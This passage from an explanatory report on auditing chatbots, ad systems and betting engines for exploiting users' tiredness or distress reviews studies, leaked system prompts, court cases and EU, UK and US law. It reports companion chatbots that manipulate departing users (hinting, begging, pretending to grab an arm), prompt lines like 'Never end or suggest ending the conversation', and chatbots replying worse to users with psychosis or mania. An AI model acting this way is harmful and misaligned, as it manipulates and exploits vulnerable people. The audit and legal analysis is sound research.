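| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to abandon it | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

People who stayed were mostly curious or annoyed, and greater enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of those who sent another message, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The hint kept people longest without making them more likely to give up the app. An optimizer rewarded for both session length and retention could therefore learn to use it, and a company that monitored only cancellations would see no problem.

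These experiments do not show that any app targets impaired people. A user who says goodbye is not necessarily impaired, and the researchers did not vary how tired or upset the simulated users were. They also could not tell whether the apps had learned the replies. On three of the apps, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may simply have had clingy personalities.

An auditor could extend the study by De Freitas and colleagues by using the same goodbye with different reasons for leaving. In one version, the user would be leaving because she is exhausted and has work in the morning, and in the other because a friend has arrived. If the manipulation rate were 47% for exhaustion and 37% for the friend, the auditor would need about 380 goodbyes of each kind to detect the difference reliably, which is more than the study collected per app.

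### Simulated patients

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied the mental health of simulated users. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

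Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they tended to rise as conversations went on. Psychologically healthy users with the same aims got less concerning replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best and Grok 4 worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except Grok. All nine models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

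The researchers also had 27 clinicians rate some of the replies. The clinicians' ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49 and with one another at 0.41. This supports the automated scoring but also shows how much clinicians disagree about what counts as a concerning reply.

One of their experiments is especially useful for studying passing states. They found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, rewrote the user's message just before it to be calmer, and had the chatbot reply again. As a control, they had it reply again to the original message. Replies to the calmer message were much less concerning, so what the user had just said was part of the cause.

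However, the calmer message may have changed the user's plan as well as her mood, and a less dangerous plan would have given the chatbot fewer chances to respond badly. The five vulnerabilities also stayed constant throughout each conversation, and the simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore measured how badly chatbots can treat vulnerable people under pressure, not whether they treat the same person worse on a bad night.

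### The same person, rested and distressed

An auditor could test whether a chatbot responds differently depending on a user's temporary state by changing only that state between conversations. For example, a user might ask whether she should lend $3,000 to her brother, who has not repaid an earlier loan. Her history, the facts and the question would stay the same, but she would be rested in one conversation and exhausted or distressed in others. Another version should make her cheerful, because Li and colleagues found that even joy made chatbots less critical.

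The auditor should choose a question for which the user's state does not change what good advice would be. Asking whether to drive home tonight would not work, because a chatbot should answer differently when the user is exhausted. With the loan, it might reasonably be gentler or suggest waiting until morning, but it should not recommend the loan more strongly. The auditor could score the replies separately for kindness, quality of advice, and attempts to prolong the conversation or sell something. She would run each version many times, since chatbots' replies vary, and start each conversation with a fresh account so that the app had no memory of the others.

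Language models may imitate tired writing as unconvincingly as scripts imitate tired scrolling. The auditor could instead ask volunteers to write about the same dilemma on an evening when they are rested and on another when they are exhausted. She would edit the messages so that the facts and the question matched, then send them from test accounts. This would expose the chatbot to real signs of fatigue without giving its advice to an exhausted person.

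### Where a worse reply comes from

If the distressed user gets worse advice, the chatbot may have learned from users' ratings that distressed people reward such advice, as simulated users did in the training experiments. Or a developer may have written an instruction that has this effect. Most chatbot products give the model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see.

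In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 AI products. A language model suggested which instructions protected users or worked against them, and trained annotators checked its suggestions. Three experts then made the final decisions, labelling an instruction problematic only if they all agreed. At least one problematic instruction appeared in 34 products (38.6%), although protective instructions were far more common overall. One prompt had the chatbot promise never to close a conversation with its answer. Another included the instruction "Never end or suggest ending the conversation," which the experts considered borderline. Even without any learning from users, an instruction like that could produce the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found.

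Some instructions deal directly with distress. One prompt included the line "Never discuss sensitive, personal, or emotional topics" and told the model to offer no support if the user persisted. These instructions would make the chatbot less helpful to people who are upset, and an auditor could mistake the result for learned behaviour. Another prompt told Claude to respond to a person's distress instead of giving the information requested. This also treats distressed people differently, but it probably helps them.

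Lin and colleagues took the prompts from public collections of leaked or disclosed material and checked them partly by comparing copies from different collections. Many of the prompts came from coding tools and other software agents, where a common problem was acting without asking the user first. The 38.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for companion apps.

If the auditor has a copy of an app's system prompt and access to the same model, she can run her paired conversations with and without the prompt. The results might look like this:

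| Share of replies giving bad advice | Rested | Distressed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Model with the app's system prompt | 20% | 35% | 15 |

The prompt makes the advice worse for everyone, but the gap between the two groups is the same without it, so the gap must come from the model. If the model alone gave bad advice to 10% of each group, the gap would come from the prompt. In either case, the auditor should also test the app itself, because its company may have added memory, safety filters or a newer prompt.

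General agreeableness could also explain the problem, because a chatbot that endorses everyone's plans will endorse more bad plans from distressed people if they propose more of them. The paired conversations rule this out by keeping the plan the same. The cheerful version would show whether the chatbot becomes more agreeable whenever a user expresses strong feelings.

Even a gap that appears only for distressed users, and without a system prompt, may not come from training on users' reactions. The model could have learned the behavior from human writing, since people often avoid contradicting a friend who is upset. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training on user feedback. They can do this with an open model they train themselves, but for a commercial chatbot they would need the company to provide both versions.

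## Internal documents, court cases and what the law requires to be shown

Companies seldom give outsiders two versions of a model to compare, but leaks, lawsuits and regulators sometimes bring out their internal documents. These are good evidence of what staff measured, knew or wanted, but they don't establish what the model learned. Engineers may never act on a marketing manager's memo about reaching tired customers, and a model can learn to reach those customers without any such memo. The most useful documents for an auditor are often routine ones that list a model's inputs and the outcome it is rewarded for.

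### Facebook's report on insecure teenagers

In 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* obtained a 23-page document that Facebook had shared with an advertiser. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how algorithms could use posts and interactions to work out when users as young as 14 felt "worthless", "insecure" or "stressed", most of which are passing states. It also explained how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

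Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* called the newspaper's premise misleading and denied that the company offered tools to target people by emotional state. The company said that an Australian researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. It also said that the research had not gone through the usual review.

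This denial covers the options that Facebook sells to advertisers, but not the delivery system. That system picks viewers partly by predicting who will respond, as the experiments with near-transparent images showed. If teenagers clicked on beauty advertisements more often when they felt insecure, the system could learn to show them more at those times, and Facebook's statement about its tools would still be true.

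Later disclosures suggest senior staff were unsure. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, published text messages about the company's response to the story. Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether Facebook really couldn't confirm that it did not target people by insecurity or feelings. The deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." Grassley thinks the messages make the public denial look misleading. They are weaker evidence that the targeting took place, because Facebook would have had to give the same answer if it had never tested its delivery system for this.

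Senators quoted in a statement on Capitol Releases said that Meta, formerly Facebook, had neither fully answered Grassley's letter nor disputed the messages. Grassley was still asking for a full response in July 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who used to work on policy at Facebook, makes much stronger allegations. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she told the Senate that the company systematically identified teenagers in fragile emotional states and sold advertisers access to them. She also alleged that it taught advertisers to profile people's "temporary states of mind" and reach them at the best moment. The documents she cites there show less than she alleges. One is marketing research on how brands can appeal to emotions,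 and the other is a patent application for inferring personality characteristics such as emotional stability, which is a lasting trait.

One of her allegations, which Grassley's letter repeats, is that when a girl deleted a selfie, advertisers would target her with beauty products and weight-loss supplements. An auditor with Meta's logs could test this by comparing the advertisements each girl saw in the hours before and after she deleted a selfie. The same comparison for deletions of other photographs, such as pictures of food, would show how much of any change came from being active on the site.

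### What Sky Betting held on one gambler

A British lawsuit shows in more detail what data a betting company held. A man known as RTM sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming (SBG) over marketing he received between 2017 and 2019, when he was a problem gambler. The High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2026), mainly because the High Court had used the wrong test of consent.

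According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the evidence showed that SBG kept about 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* reports that RTM's lawyer said the data included a customer's favourite time of day for gambling. One model predicted whether people who bet before matches would also bet during them. Another flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve the offers it made them. The High Court described "something of a continuous feedback loop", in which customers' responses to marketing informed later marketing.

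An engine with these data would have had many proxies for a customer having a bad night. But a favourite time of day is a habit that takes months to establish, and even a policy that ignored her current state could use it. The activity flag might come closer to detecting a passing state, depending on what "abnormally" meant. Comparing a customer with her own past could pick out a night when she was chasing losses, while comparing her with other customers would mostly pick out heavy gamblers.

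RTM argued that SBG's profiling and marketing fed his compulsive gambling throughout the period, so the court did not need to decide whether the company's software targeted the nights when he was least able to resist.

SBG also had a system to stop marketing to high-risk customers, but it never classified RTM as high risk. Computer Weekly quotes the High Court's explanation that he could not reach the financial triggers "even when he was spending all the money he could get his hands on". SBG's witnesses accepted that some of its most valuable customers might also be those most at risk.

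Another former customer used his legal right to see his data and found his profile. After he stopped gambling, Sky Bet's software marked him as someone to "win back" and estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he returned, according to Jordan News' *What a gambling app knows about you*. He received a slots promotion after the software flagged him as likely to open it. This shows that the company pursued a lapsed customer, but software can predict that someone will open an email without information about whether he is craving a bet that evening.

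Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), investigated whether Sky Bet was deliberately misusing personal data to target vulnerable gamblers. It found no evidence of this but reprimanded the company over its advertising cookies, as Racing Post's *Sky Bet reprimanded by data watchdog for using advertising cookies* reports. The finding is reassuring about the intentions of Sky Bet's staff but much less informative about what the company's models had learned.

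### Consent given in a bad state

The High Court held that consent depends partly on what the person thought and how autonomous the choice was, in reasoning that Lord Justice Warby quotes at length in the lead judgment on appeal. It said that a ticked box is evidence of consent, but that the person who ticked it might have been "under a temporary or permanent incapacity". The High Court judge found that gambling had impaired RTM's autonomy, so his consent was not good enough. On that reasoning, a customer who opted in to marketing at 2 a.m. while drunk might later have been able to challenge the messages that followed.

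The Court of Appeal rejected this approach. A company must show that the customer clearly indicated agreement, and that the indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These are objective questions about what passed between the company and the customer and the structure of their relationship, and the individual's vulnerability is irrelevant to them. SBG and the ICO had suggested an exception when the company knew, or ought to have known, about a customer's condition. The court refused, partly because someone would then have to establish whether the customer had a disorder, whether it impaired her consent and whether the company knew.

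However, the court suggested another argument that suits passing states. Data protection law also requires companies to process data fairly, and the court said processing might be unfair "at a time when" the company knew or should have known that something had compromised a person's ability to choose. The court only suggested this, because RTM had not argued it. His complaints of unfairness concern SBG's privacy notices, so the High Court may not test the suggestion even when his remaining claims return there.

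Proving what a company knew can be difficult. 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in “Landmark” Gambling Dispute* describes a case in which a Mr Gibson alleged that Betfair knew or ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2025.

### Night-time use in the TikTok and Meta cases

In February 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission considered that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings.

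The Commission can make this case without showing that the recommender treats a tired teenager differently from a rested one. The Commission treats time spent on TikTok at night as a warning sign that the company should have investigated. An auditor would still have to find out whether the recommender had learned to cause that night-time use.

Two American juries found against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had addicted her as a child. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety and had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices, which state law defines partly as taking grossly unfair advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, experience or capacity. That definition could cover an exhausted adult, but the New Mexico case concerned children. Neither verdict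 required proof that a ranking system responds to a person's mood at a given time.

### What each rule asks for

The main rules differ on whether a temporary state counts and whether the company has to know about it. Legislators did not write any of them with systems that learn when to target people in mind.

| Rule | Can a passing state count? | Must the company know of it? | Most relevant question |
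|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, if a manipulative technique is involved | No | Inducement |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Only if it is a social or economic situation, such as sudden debt | No | Reliance on impairment |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 9(c) | Yes, if it is grave enough to impair judgement | Yes | Reliance on impairment |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Yes, as a reason why people could not avoid the harm | No | Later regret |
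| UK data protection law, as the Court of Appeal suggested | Yes | It knew or should have known | None of the four |

The last row is unusual because a company might be acting unfairly if it processes someone's data when it should know that she cannot choose properly, even if it sends her the same messages on all other nights.

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The list does not include fatigue or drunkenness. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, a social or economic situation can be temporary, as with unemployment or heavy debt, but problems that anyone might have, such as loneliness, do not count. The ban could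 therefore protect a customer who is temporarily in debt but not one who is only exhausted.

The guidelines add that Article 5(1)(a) might cover the exploitation of loneliness. That ban applies to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The harm need not be intended, and the guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training.

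A plain bonus offer at 2 a.m. may still fall outside the ban. The engine has not impaired the customer's ability to decide, because she was already exhausted when the offer arrived. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if the engine had kept her awake with a series of free bets. One lost deposit might not count as significant harm either, although harms can be added together under the guidelines.

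Older consumer law fits the betting app's behaviour more closely. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, one factor a court must consider in deciding whether a trader used undue influence is whether the trader knowingly exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". The Commission's 2021 guidance gives the example of a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements accordingly. A passing state can therefore count, but a court would probably be more willing to accept that a recent bereavement is grave enough than that a late night is.

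In the United States, the test is harm instead. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses can be substantial if enough people suffer them. In the three-group trial imagined earlier, the full policy caused 14 regretted deposits per 1,000 messages and the state-blind policy caused 10. At a million messages a week and $50 a deposit, the difference would be $200,000 a week.

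The company would reply that customers could have muted the app. Evidence of impairment would help the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) respond, since turning down an offer may be much harder after twenty hours awake. The company could also argue that most people enjoy its bonuses. A good answer would be to show that a state-blind policy kept most of the benefits and caused fewer regrets.

The EU may eventually adopt a rule that fits better. In 2025 the Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act meant to address addictive design and personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, and it planned to propose the law in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to approve a proposal, so companies have no duties under it yet.

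### Proving that a message changed a decision

Both bans in the AI Act, and the directive's rules on undue influence, concern decisions a person would not otherwise have taken. This is close to the definition of uplift, so a randomised trial is the natural kind of evidence.

In the earlier example, a bonus raises the chance of a deposit from 4% to 12% when the customer is exhausted and from 4% to 6% when she is rested. Assuming that bonuses never deter anyone from depositing, about 8 of every 12 exhausted customers who deposit after a bonus would not have done so without it. The chance that the bonus made the difference for any one of them is therefore about 67%, which is more likely than not. For a rested customer who deposits after a bonus, the chance is about 33%.

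The result depends heavily on how many people would have deposited anyway. If the bonus raised the deposit rate among exhausted customers from 10% to 16%, it would account for only 6 of every 16 deposits, or about 38%. A regulator could still show that the engine had caused thousands of extra deposits, but an individual customer might struggle to prove that hers was one of them. Courts may also want evidence about her in particular, such as a message she sent that evening saying she was going to bed.

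### When a company counts as knowing

Requiring awareness is a problem when the optimizer has learned its timing on its own. The betting app's staff may not know that the engine favours exhausted customers. Under the directive, their ignorance could protect the company, which gives them a reason not to look.

Once the company has read an auditor's report that its engine sends more offers to exhausted people because they deposit more, it can hardly claim to be unaware of the practice, although it might still deny knowing about a particular customer on a particular night. The auditor should therefore record when she delivered her findings and which version of the engine was running at the time.

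The company's own safety tools can also establish what it knew. Suppose one model detects at 1.50 a.m. that a customer is chasing her losses, and ten minutes later the marketing engine sends her a bonus. The company had the information in its systems, even if the two teams never spoke. RTM's case shows how a company can avoid having such information, intentionally or not, by setting its warning threshold so high that a customer of modest means could never realistically reach it. A court could examine that threshold under a test of what the company "should have known".

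SBG conceded that a gambling company could not rely on its own "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for marketing to a problem gambler if it had grounds to know about the problem. The Court of Appeal noted that the High Court had made no finding that SBG had such grounds.

### Who can demand logs and models

Anyone in Britain or the EU can ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. RTM began with such requests, but his lawyers told Computer Weekly that they produced only a small portion of what SBG later had to disclose in court. Volunteers could still request their data and compare the times of the messages they received with their sleep records. The replies would probably leave out the occasions when the engine evaluated a possible message but did not send it, which an auditor needs to calculate message rates.

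Researchers have a stronger right under Article 40 of the DSA. They can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large platform's internal data to study risks to the EU, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets.

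This procedure has been available since October 2025. The detailed rules list the kinds of data that researchers might request, including what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. These would cover much of what an auditor needs from a log. A regulator is better placed than a researcher to run the offline tests, which need a copy of the model, because the Commission can order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms.

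The first enforcement of Article 40 concerned a weaker right, access to data that is already public. An auditor could not use that data to find out what a tired person saw at 2 a.m. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for the same kind of failing.

The US Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to hand over documents and data. It can also order them to answer questions for a general study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, asking, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm.

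The auditor could not use Article 40 of the DSA to get the betting app's logs. The article covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and an app that sends promotions to its own customers is not a platform in the DSA's sense. The auditor would need the company's cooperation, a court order, or a gambling regulator that makes access to the logs a condition of the licence.
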